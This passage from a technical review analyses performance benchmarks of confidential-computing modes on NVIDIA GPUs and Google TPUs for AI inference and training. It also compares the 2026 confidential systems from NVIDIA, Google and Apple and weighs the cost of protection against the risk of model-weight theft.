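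Measurements on real GPUs show the same trend. Yin and Wang measured a throughput loss of about 10 percent on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14 percent on Hopper and 25 to 30 percent on Blackwell for busy servers running vLLM. Faster arithmetic explains only part of that gap, because Blackwell's launches are also slower and its switches can no longer add up data.

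Conversely, the same delay matters less when a step takes longer. When Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM, the time between tokens rose by 118 percent with a single short request and by 49 percent with 32 long ones. On one B300, Gemma 4 31B lost 22 percent of its throughput with 128-token prompts and replies, but 11 percent with 8,192-token prompts and 512-token replies.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies, increases the overhead of confidential mode. The program guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them together, which adds exchanges between the CPU and GPU. When Verma and Drean turned it on, the overhead on one Blackwell GPU rose from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent.

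### CUDA graphs

The software changes these groups tested leave the encryption and firewall in place. They make the program cross the protected boundary less often, or stop it from waiting at each crossing.

A CUDA graph reduces the number of launches. The program records a fixed sequence of GPU functions once, and the CPU can then replay it with a single command. To measure the gain, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of a language model with 181 launches.

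| How the program sends its work | Protection off | Protection on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One launch at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 140% |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 4% |

The graph makes little difference on an unprotected GPU but removes nearly all the overhead on a protected one. In the first row, protection added 3,714 microseconds over 181 launches, or about 20 microseconds per launch, so the estimate of 12 can be too low.

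Real serving programs benefit less from graphs because they cannot easily record all their work. A graph has fixed sizes, while users' texts vary in length. vLLM therefore splits its graphs at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier text, and sends the remaining work separately, which accounts for Asad and Grunseid's 185 launches. Even these partial graphs help a great deal. In confidential mode, the same vLLM server produced 1,179 tokens per second with them and 127 without any graphs. Verma and Drean found that running vLLM without graphs raised the decode overhead by another 25 to 35 percentage points.

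SGLang's developers have worked on recording more of the model in CUDA graphs. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) covers graphs for the whole step, graphs with breaks, and graphs for prefill, which require padding prompts to a fixed length. In a test by Asad and Grunseid with 16 simultaneous requests, prefill graphs cut the time to first token from 1,114 to 380 milliseconds in confidential mode and from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds without protection, so this gain has little to do with confidential computing.

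NVIDIA's GPUs can begin preparing one function before the previous one has finished. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, this overlap works as expected in confidential mode only if the program uses CUDA graphs.

### Moving token readback to a worker thread

At the end of each decode step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Modern serving programs normally request this small copy and prepare the next step without waiting for it, since the tokens that step needs are still in the GPU's memory. In confidential mode, the request blocks the program until the copy is complete, so the next step starts late and the GPU sits idle.

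Asad and Grunseid saw this on a B200 running Qwen3-8B with the standard version of SGLang. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 39 percent. The GPU was busy 57 percent of the time, down from 74 percent, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts because it was idle more often.

The fix is to move the copy to a worker thread, a second line of execution within the same program. The worker waits for the tokens while the main thread prepares and launches the next step. This cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected server.

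Asad and Grunseid summarize the improvement as a drop from 35–39 percent to under 1 percent, but the first figure is for Qwen3-8B and the second is for Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model on which any fixed delay would be a smaller share of each step. Qwen2.5-72B also did worse in a wider test of ten combinations of prompt and reply length, with a median loss of 1.2 percent and a maximum of 6.5 percent. The fall in time per token is better evidence that the worker thread itself removes the delay.

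TensorRT-LLM and NVIDIA's patched SGLang use the same method. Verma and Drean measured an overhead as low as about 1 percent with TensorRT-LLM, compared with the 21 to 26 percent they report for vLLM on a single GPU. The programs also differ in other ways, so the worker thread may not account for the whole gap.

Yin and Wang wrote a similar patch for vLLM, about 30 lines long. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised confidential throughput on a B300 from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the unprotected server. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap and brought the server to 92 percent of unprotected throughput, although Yin and Wang write that it closes up to 92 percent of the gap. They did not have time to repeat this test on the B300. On an H200, the same idea improved throughput by 6 to 7 percent.

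### When the default scheduler makes things worse

vLLM's default scheduler, called asynchronous, overlaps the end of one step with the preparation of the next. A simpler synchronous scheduler finishes each step before it starts another. On an ordinary GPU the asynchronous one is faster. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode reverses this. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on one B300 with 128 simultaneous requests:

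| Scheduler | Protection off | Protection on | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s | 21% |
| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s | 1% |

Copies in confidential mode run one at a time, so the overlap saves nothing. vLLM still has to coordinate the copies it has started, and Yin and Wang estimate that this adds about 4 milliseconds to each step. An operator can switch to the synchronous scheduler with one command-line option.

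The 1 percent loss in the second row is the difference between two synchronous servers. An operator deciding whether to use confidential mode would lose 9 percent, because the fastest protected server produced 4,104 tokens per second and the fastest unprotected one 4,522. The difference is larger for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Yin and Wang report that the option recovered about 80 percent of the loss on one such model. Throughput rose from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, but the default server without protection produced 5,282, so the protected one was still 19 percent slower.

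The gain also varies. In a second series of tests, again with 128 requests, the option raised throughput only from 3,629 to 3,856 tokens per second. With 512 requests, it made no difference. On the H200, the default setting lost its advantage in confidential mode, and the two schedulers performed about equally.

### Launches or copies

The two most detailed studies disagree about why vLLM slows down. Yin and Wang attribute a 26 percent loss to small copies and the scheduler, and rule out launches. Asad and Grunseid attribute most of their single-GPU losses to launches and forced waiting. Their tests differed considerably:

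| | Asad and Grunseid, vLLM | Asad and Grunseid, SGLang | Yin and Wang, vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | B200 | B200 | B300 |
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Simultaneous requests | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| Time per step, protection off | 4.5 ms | 5.5 ms | 21.5 ms |
| Time added by protection | 2.3 ms | 2.8 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Explanation offered | 185 launches | Waiting for token readback | Six small copies and the scheduler |

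Neither group's explanation accounts for the delay the other measured. If 185 launches each took 12 microseconds longer in Yin and Wang's test, they would add 2.2 milliseconds, a quarter of the measured delay. Yin and Wang's six small copies took about 1.4 milliseconds each, more than 8 milliseconds in total, but the whole delay in Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test was 2.3 milliseconds.

Yin and Wang argue that copies cause the slowdown, based on data from a profiler, a tool that records how long each operation takes. Copies that move small lists of numbers to the GPU slowed from 32 to 1,389 microseconds on average. These 1,138 copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that protection added. But when Yin and Wang changed vLLM to combine some of these copies or reuse their memory, the time per token improved by 1 millisecond at most, while changing the scheduler had a much larger effect.

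This suggests the copies were slow mainly because they had to wait for other transfers. Yin and Wang estimate a fixed delay of 330 microseconds per copy, which would add about 2 milliseconds to a step with six copies, whichever scheduler vLLM used. But with the synchronous scheduler, protection added 0.36 milliseconds per step. Unless that scheduler makes far fewer copies, the fixed delay must be shorter than they estimate. They acknowledge that they inferred the 330 microseconds from timings and could not observe the hardware directly.

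The same result helps explain why launches mattered so little in the test. In a step of more than 20 milliseconds, the CPU has plenty of time to send launches ahead while the GPU is still working, so the extra delay stays hidden. In a step of 4.5 milliseconds, the GPU is more likely to finish its current work before the next command arrives. Launch delays should therefore matter most for small models with few users, while a program that tries to overlap its copies can lose time at any model size.

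Asad and Grunseid give two explanations for the delay in their vLLM test. They first attribute all of it to launches, but later cite the same result as an example of what happens without a worker thread. Both could contribute, but they cannot each account for the whole delay. Yin and Wang tested a remedy for each cause separately on a vLLM server with 128 requests. Full graphs did slightly worse than partial ones, while the worker thread raised throughput from 3,629 to 3,942 tokens per second. This fits the idea that launches matter little when steps are long. Asad and Grunseid did not publish the same pair of tests for their small model on vLLM, where launches should matter more. NVIDIA says the delay in submitting work is often the larger factor in inference, but its benchmark combines the fixes for both problems, so it does not show how much each one helps.

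### Splitting a model across fewer GPUs

When several GPUs share a model, the remedies for launches and readback leave the cost of communication over NVLink. An operator can reduce it by using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model. Verma and Drean compared tensor parallelism on four and eight B300s, running Kimi K2.6 with vLLM:

| Simultaneous requests | Lost throughput, four GPUs | Lost throughput, eight GPUs |
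|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 54% |
| 4 | 36% | 57% |
| 128 | 27% | 32% |

They recommend running two copies of a model on four GPUs each instead of one copy on eight, particularly for services that need quick replies.

With patched software, the losses were much smaller but followed the same pattern. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, on B200s. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 2,048, confidential mode reduced throughput by about 3 percent on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. Four GPUs produced 94 percent as many tokens as eight, so two copies of the model, each on four GPUs, could produce nearly twice as many tokens as one copy on eight. That gain is far larger than the saving in overhead, and it also applies without confidential mode.

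Reply length mattered more. With replies of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14.4 percent. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to prefill, in which the GPUs exchange large amounts of data over encrypted links. A long reply spreads that delay over more tokens. Their exact figures are uncertain, because two single runs with the same settings gave losses of 4.8 and 1.1 percent. The figure of about 3 percent is more reliable, since it comes from two sessions with five runs in each mode.

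Dividing the work differently can avoid some of the communication. In data parallelism, each GPU handles the attention layers for its own users, so those layers need no all-reduce. Asad and Grunseid tested a model divided this way, and its loss fell from 11 percent with 4,000-token prompts to 2 percent with 32,000-token prompts. A model that used tensor parallelism in its attention layers had a loss that rose from 9 to 14.5 percent over the same range. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so the results support the explanation but don't prove it.

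### Loading models and restoring caches

Yin and Wang report their largest improvement in loading. GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 gigabytes, took 287 seconds to load into a confidential B300 with vLLM's default method. They reduced this to 8.4 seconds in stages:

| Loading method, all in confidential mode | Time on B300 |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287 s |
| Default with eight threads | 57 s |
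| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36 s |
| Eight reusable CUDA contexts | 20 s |
| The same, with contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 s |

A CUDA context is a program's working session with the GPU. Adding queues within one context does not speed up encrypted copies, but adding contexts can, because each can carry its own copies. On the RTX PRO 6000, the total copy rate rose from about 5 gigabytes per second with one context to 35 gigabytes per second with 24 contexts. NVIDIA attributes the limit on the number of contexts to the number of secure copy channels in the hardware.

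Creating eight contexts also took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9, so Yin and Wang create them before loading starts and close them in the background afterwards. The 8.4-second result excludes most of that work.

Both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the improvement from 287 to 8.4 seconds does not show how much that mode slows loading. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls it a 34-fold "model-load slowdown". At the 11 gigabytes per second that one protected context can sustain, copying the weights takes less than 6 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must have gone to other parts of loading, such as reading and preparing the files. Determining how much of that time was due to confidential mode would require timing the default loader on an unprotected B300.

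Yin and Wang did measure another kind of bulk copy, restoring a KV cache from main memory, with and without confidential mode. When vLLM had to restore 1.1 gigabytes, confidential mode raised the average time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The lower transfer rate accounts for less than 100 milliseconds of the increase. Switching to the synchronous scheduler reduced the time to 413 milliseconds, which suggests that the restore had been competing with vLLM's other copies.

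A server can also reduce the slowdown by moving less data. By default, vLLM saved many cache blocks that it never used again. Yin and Wang configured it to save only blocks that had occurred at least twice, which reduced the data leaving an RTX PRO 6000 from 2.3 gigabytes to 2.3 megabytes. The time to first token fell from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. On Hopper, PipeLLM was instead designed to hide the delay from such transfers by encrypting data early.

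### Training

Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of 10 to 13 percent for training on eight GPUs, while Verma and Drean report losses of 18 to 32 percent. Asad and Grunseid's range measures added time and excludes a slower run with 8-bit numbers. The table shows all the results converted to lost throughput.

| Source | Training run | GPUs | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion weights | 8 B200s | 10% |
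| Asad and Grunseid | Ordinary model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 8 B200s | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, 8-bit | 8 B200s | 19% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300s | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300s | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200s | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200s | 32% |

LoRA produced the highest figure in Verma and Drean's range. This method trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. It does less arithmetic in each step but needs many of the same commands and exchanges, so the fixed delays take a larger share of the time.

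Among runs that trained all the weights, the gap is narrower, at 10–19 percent against 18–21 percent. Asad and Grunseid attribute their slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. Launches are unlikely to matter much in their 41-billion-weight run, because each step took about 14 seconds. If each launch took 31 microseconds longer, 10,000 launches per step would add about 2 percent.

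Verma and Drean's results are harder to explain by encrypted communication. The H200s sent their NVLink traffic in plaintext and still lost 18 and 32 percent, about as much as the B300s. The comparison is not exact because the H200s trained a smaller model, but NVLink encryption cannot have caused their losses. Verma and Drean point to launches, copies between CPU and GPU, encrypted main memory and the coordination of communication.

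Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the 8-bit run is also doubtful, because without protection the 8-bit step took slightly longer than the 16-bit step (14.5 seconds against 13.95). They argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step, which makes communication a larger part of it. Their measurements support their recommendation to use 16-bit training in confidential mode, but the cause of the 8-bit result is unclear.

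The groups also used different training software. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, which is designed to divide large models among GPUs, while Verma and Drean used ready-made recipes from NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel. Verma and Drean do not report how long their training steps took, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from shorter steps and how much from the software.

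## 2026: protection extends to whole racks, Google's TPU and machines run by others

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which one protected environment covers 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Google followed in November with TPU 8tx, the first confidential version of its own AI accelerator. In between, Apple began running part of its private AI service on Google's servers, and NVIDIA introduced a way for AI developers to place their models in other companies' data centres.

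Most available information about these systems comes from the companies that sell them. NVIDIA and Google claim that protection barely reduces speed, but the detailed studies by Yin and Wang, Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid covered only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

### Vera Rubin: one protected environment for a rack

NVIDIA already sold racks of 72 GPUs in the Blackwell generation, with its own Grace CPUs as hosts. NVIDIA's table comparing Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. Without a TEE on the CPU, the GPU's driver and the keys it holds have no hardware protection from the operator.

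On its product page, NVIDIA describes the new rack as a single security domain that includes the GPUs, the CPUs and the links between them. A model that needs dozens of GPUs could therefore run inside one trust boundary. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the largest partition had eight GPUs.

The rack also changes how the CPU and GPU communicate. In the servers that researchers benchmarked, PCIe connected the two chips. Vera Rubin uses NVLink-C2C, a direct chip-to-chip connection that lets programs treat the CPU's memory and the GPU's HBM as one pool. The table gives maximum rates, and those for the links add both directions together. The HBM figures come from VentureBeat's reporting.

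| Connection | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, GPU to GPU | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s |
| NVLink-C2C, CPU to GPU | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| PCIe | 256 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
| HBM | About 8,000 GB/s | About 22,000 GB/s |

VentureBeat also reports that the rack encrypts every bus across the GPUs, CPUs and NVLink network. NVIDIA is less specific on its product page, where it promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That could mean encryption, a firewall or both.

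The difference matters most for HBM, which the H100 protects with a firewall but does not encrypt. Encrypting it would be harder on Rubin. If each AES unit processes 2 billion 16-byte blocks per second, a Rubin GPU would need about 690 units to keep up with its memory, compared with about 105 for the H100. NVIDIA may have found room for them, but customers can't conclude that from the word "protect".

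The Vera CPU's main memory is on removable modules, as in the servers that researchers attacked with interposers in 2025. NVIDIA does not say on its product page whether Vera's memory encryption is deterministic or whether it detects replay.

Attestation also becomes a bigger job, because a tenant who rents the whole rack has to verify 108 CPUs and GPUs, plus any switches inside the trust boundary. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84 percent of respondents reported problems with validating attestation. The survey found that 18 percent of organizations were using confidential computing in production and 57 percent were testing it.

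NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin is "ramping into full production" and that manufacturers are shipping systems based on it.

### What might make Rubin faster or slower

NVIDIA says the rack runs at nearly the speed of an unencrypted one and credits NVLink and NVLink-C2C. Its product page contains no Rubin measurements to support this. The page's "up to 98%" figure comes from NVIDIA's B300 benchmark.

Bulk copies could speed up the most. NVLink-C2C can carry up to 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, so 60 gigabytes of weights could in theory move from CPU memory to the GPU in 0.07 seconds, compared with about 5.5 seconds on a confidential B300. The improvement depends on the hardware encrypting data as it crosses the link. If the CPU still had to encrypt the data in software and pass it through a bounce buffer, the faster link would make little difference.

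Small commands are a greater risk to NVIDIA's claim. In Asad and Grunseid's test with vLLM, a step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection, and protection added 2.28. If the speed of HBM determines the length of that step, the unprotected step would take 4.51 × 8/22 = 1.64 milliseconds on Rubin. If protection still added 2.28 milliseconds, the protected step would take 3.92, and the throughput loss would rise from 34 to 58 percent. To stay near unencrypted speed with such software, NVIDIA would have to shorten the delay that protection adds. Better serving software would also help, as it did on Blackwell.

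Blackwell's switches cannot add up partial results in confidential mode, and it is also unknown whether Rubin's can. If they cannot, the GPUs will have to do it. A ring of eight GPUs needs 14 rounds of communication for each all-reduce, while a ring of 72 needs 142. Software can choose methods with fewer rounds, but an operator who spreads tensor parallelism over much of the rack could still lose more speed than one who keeps it within a small group.

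These estimates apply only to racks with Vera CPUs. NVIDIA also sells an eight-GPU Rubin server, HGX Rubin NVL8, with either Vera processors or x86 processors from Intel or AMD. A customer who chooses x86 depends on that company's memory protection and on whether the server supports TEE-I/O, which Blackwell servers still lacked in the 2026 benchmarks.

### TPU 8tx: an existing chip with a new host

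Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are AI accelerators that Google designs for its own models and rents to cloud customers. On 9 November, Google announced two additions to its eighth generation in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the confidential one, TPU 8tx, uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t training chip, with 216 gigabytes of HBM.

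The main changes are in the hardware around the TPU. Google replaced its own Axion CPUs with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors, which support SEV. AMD calls the result the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).

TechRadar summarizes AMD's account of how the protection works:

1. SEV protects the data in the host's main memory.
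2. Before a TPU can use that memory, the system checks its identity and security configuration.
3. A TPU that passes gets direct access to the protected memory.
4. Prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in host memory and in transit.
5. While the TPU computes, hardware isolation protects the data.

Direct access matters most for speed because it should make the bounce buffer unnecessary. ServeTheHome, a server hardware publication, reports that the TPU connects to its host over fifth-generation PCIe. At the rates Yin and Wang measured on a B300, filling 216 gigabytes of HBM would take about 4 seconds with direct access and 20 through a bounce buffer. These figures come from a different accelerator, so they show only the likely size of the benefit.

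AMD's wording also suggests that data in the TPU's memory is isolated but not encrypted. AMD promises encryption for host memory and for data in transit, but "hardware isolation" once the TPU is running. This would be the same choice NVIDIA made for the H100.

TechRadar found no stated reason for dropping Axion. It notes that Google's list of supported confidential virtual machines contains only AMD and Intel hardware, so a confidential Axion host would have needed a new chain of trust. AMD says Google's security experts have thoroughly reviewed its security processor's firmware.

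### Google's claim of a near-zero penalty

Google says that TPU 8tx protects data with a near-zero performance penalty and has up to two times lower latency than TPU 8t. Comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of protection on speed, because they also differ in their host processors and in the networks between their chips. TPU 8tx uses Boardfly, a network that Google designed for lower latency and had already used in its TPU 8i inference system.

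Google's claim of a "near-zero" slowdown is plausible for long calculations inside the chip, since confidential GPUs also do arithmetic at nearly full speed. TPUs may also need fewer commands than GPUs, because Google's compiler plans much of the work in advance. But the speed of short replies depends on the delay of each exchange with the host, which Google's general claim does not cover. A useful test would run the same TPU 8tx system at full load with protection off and on, for both short and long replies.

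Google has also not published important security details, according to TechRadar. A customer with a model too large for one TPU would need to know whether Boardfly encrypts the traffic between chips or only isolates it. Customers would also want to know who signs each TPU's attestation report, and whether the host and the accelerator prove that they belong to the same machine, since checking two separate reports did not stop the TEE.fail attack.

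These details matter more because selected customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, according to Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud. He argued that the technology reduces the risk of people with physical access reaching sensitive data, even in buildings that Google does not run. However, SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which worked on the same generation of EPYC processors.

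Customers could not yet test any of this in November 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists TPU 8tx as "Coming soon" and describes it as suited to confidential inference and small-scale training for governments and regulated companies. TechRadar found Google documentation stating that customers cannot currently attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines.

### Apple's private AI service on Google's servers

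Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It ran only on servers with Apple chips, in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of this work would move to Google Cloud, the first time it had extended the service's privacy commitments to another company's data centres.

Apple says it needed the new servers for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools. Saleem (2026) gives a more practical reason in *Apple Quietly Surrenders To A Compromise On The New Siri*. The model, a custom version of Google's Gemini, reportedly has trillions of parameters, and Apple struggled to fit it on its own servers.

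The hardware is the same kind of Blackwell server that researchers have measured. An Intel processor with TDX isolates the virtual machine, and NVIDIA supplies Blackwell GPUs with encrypted communication paths and remote attestation. Google adds its Titan chip, which checks the server's hardware and firmware at startup.

Apple does not rely on these protections alone, citing side channels as one reason. Confidential computing normally just treats the host's software as hostile, but Apple also requires it to be open to inspection and to give nobody privileged access. Apple and Google therefore built an open-source host system for the service, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

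Several further measures limit the damage if one layer fails:

- Apple keeps a public-style ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service, to which entries can be added but not removed or changed.
- For any component that could leak user data, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.
- A separate process handles the first reading of network data for each request.
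- The shared inference software runs only for a short time before the system replaces it.
- A separate confidential virtual machine, closed to outside input, holds the attested keys.

The first two measures address the kind of forgery TEE.fail made possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would also have to defeat another vendor's root of trust and pass off the fake machine as one in the ledger. These measures do not stop someone from attaching an interposer to a genuine machine in the ledger. To prevent that, Apple still depends on Google to control access to its buildings.

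Apple, NVIDIA and Google gave no speed figures in their announcements. A model with 2 trillion weights would occupy a terabyte even at 4 bits per weight, so Apple would have to divide it among several GPUs and lose some speed to encrypting the communication between them. Earlier Blackwell results for large models ranged from a speed loss of at most 7.5 percent with NVIDIA's patched software to 32 percent or more on eight GPUs with vLLM, so Apple's loss probably depends mainly on its software.

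Apple, however, could not have used unprotected Google servers without breaking the privacy promise on which the service is based. It could have built larger servers of its own or offered a smaller model. Renting extra GPUs to make up for lost speed may be a small expense compared with either option.

The service began as a preview. Apple said in June that it would add protections over the summer until the full set was in place, and that it would publish its binaries and give outside researchers access to live machines. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is still running its own servers alongside Google's, and that the companies have not disclosed the capacity or regions.

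### Confidential Bare Metal

Apple protects its users' data on another company's servers. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, also want to protect their models' weights. In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal to let these developers run their models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or by the developers' own customers.

On a bare-metal server, the tenant's operating system runs directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor. NVIDIA says the model's owner operates and verifies the whole environment, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. NVIDIA's two other options, confidential virtual machines and confidential containers, divide a machine more finely. Confidential containers give each small group of programs in Kubernetes, a system for managing many servers, its own protected environment.

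Removing the hypervisor eliminates a large piece of software that could be used to attack the tenant. But the provider still controls the building, the power supply and probably some means of managing the hardware remotely, so the owner of the weights has to verify the firmware and the startup process before sending them. The tenant also has to rent the entire server, as under Protected PCIe on Hopper.

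NVIDIA's product page does not explain how data travels between the CPU and GPU in this mode. Neither does *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a news report from the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). The report lists hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control as the means of protection. It is therefore unclear whether the new mode removes the bounce buffer.

There is reason to expect some change, because the GPU might be able to read the memory of a tenant's system directly if that system does not run in a confidential virtual machine. The link to the GPU would then need its own hardware encryption, or anyone who tapped it could read the data. If the driver continued to encrypt the traffic in software, most of the old delay would remain. Removing the hypervisor would not speed up kernel launches much either if, as Asad and Grunseid believe, the encrypted command channel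 delays them.

NVIDIA extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, although its table lists no confidential computing for the Grace CPU. On such a rack, protection of data in the CPU's memory may depend on verified startup and on the tenant having the machine to itself. If that memory holds plaintext, an operator who tapped its wires could read the data without having to break deterministic encryption. Developers should ask NVIDIA how this memory is protected before placing valuable weights there.

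Several companies plan to use or support NVIDIA's expanded range. Cohere intends to add Confidential Bare Metal to Model Vault, its confidential inference service. Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which contain Grace Blackwell racks. Dell and SpaceXAI already use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect a proprietary model on customers' premises.

### How the designs compare

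The table separates what the companies have described from what remains unclear. The HBM entry for Apple's service is based on Yin and Wang's description of Blackwell.

| System | Trust boundary | Encrypted | Fenced off or unclear | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their links | All buses, according to VentureBeat | Method of protecting HBM unclear | NVIDIA's claim for Rubin, measurements only for earlier GPUs |
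| TPU 8tx | SEV-protected host and the TPUs it has checked | Host memory and data in transit | Data in the TPU isolated, links between TPUs unclear | Google's claim |
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | TDX virtual machine and Blackwell GPUs, plus inspected host software | Main memory and communication paths | HBM fenced off | No figures from Apple, other groups' Blackwell tests |
| Confidential Bare Metal | A dedicated server, without its provider | Not specified | Isolation and access control, CPU-to-GPU path unclear | NVIDIA's general claim of near-native speed |

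### When a model's owner should accept the cost

The owner of a valuable model can compare the cost of the extra machines needed to restore lost output with the expected loss from theft. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on GPUs to serve one model, and theft of the weights would cost it $1 billion. A loss of that size is plausible, given that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI research cited by VentureBeat.

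| Throughput lost | Extra cost per year | Reduction in yearly risk of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.0 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| 7.5% | $8.1 million | 0.8 percentage points |
| 32% | $47 million | 4.7 percentage points |

At the lower losses, protection is worth using even if it prevents only a small risk. At a 32 percent loss, the owner of the weights would need good reason to think that theft was likely and that confidential computing would stop it. Confidential computing is less certain to stop theft in a building whose owner wants the weights than in a well-guarded data centre.
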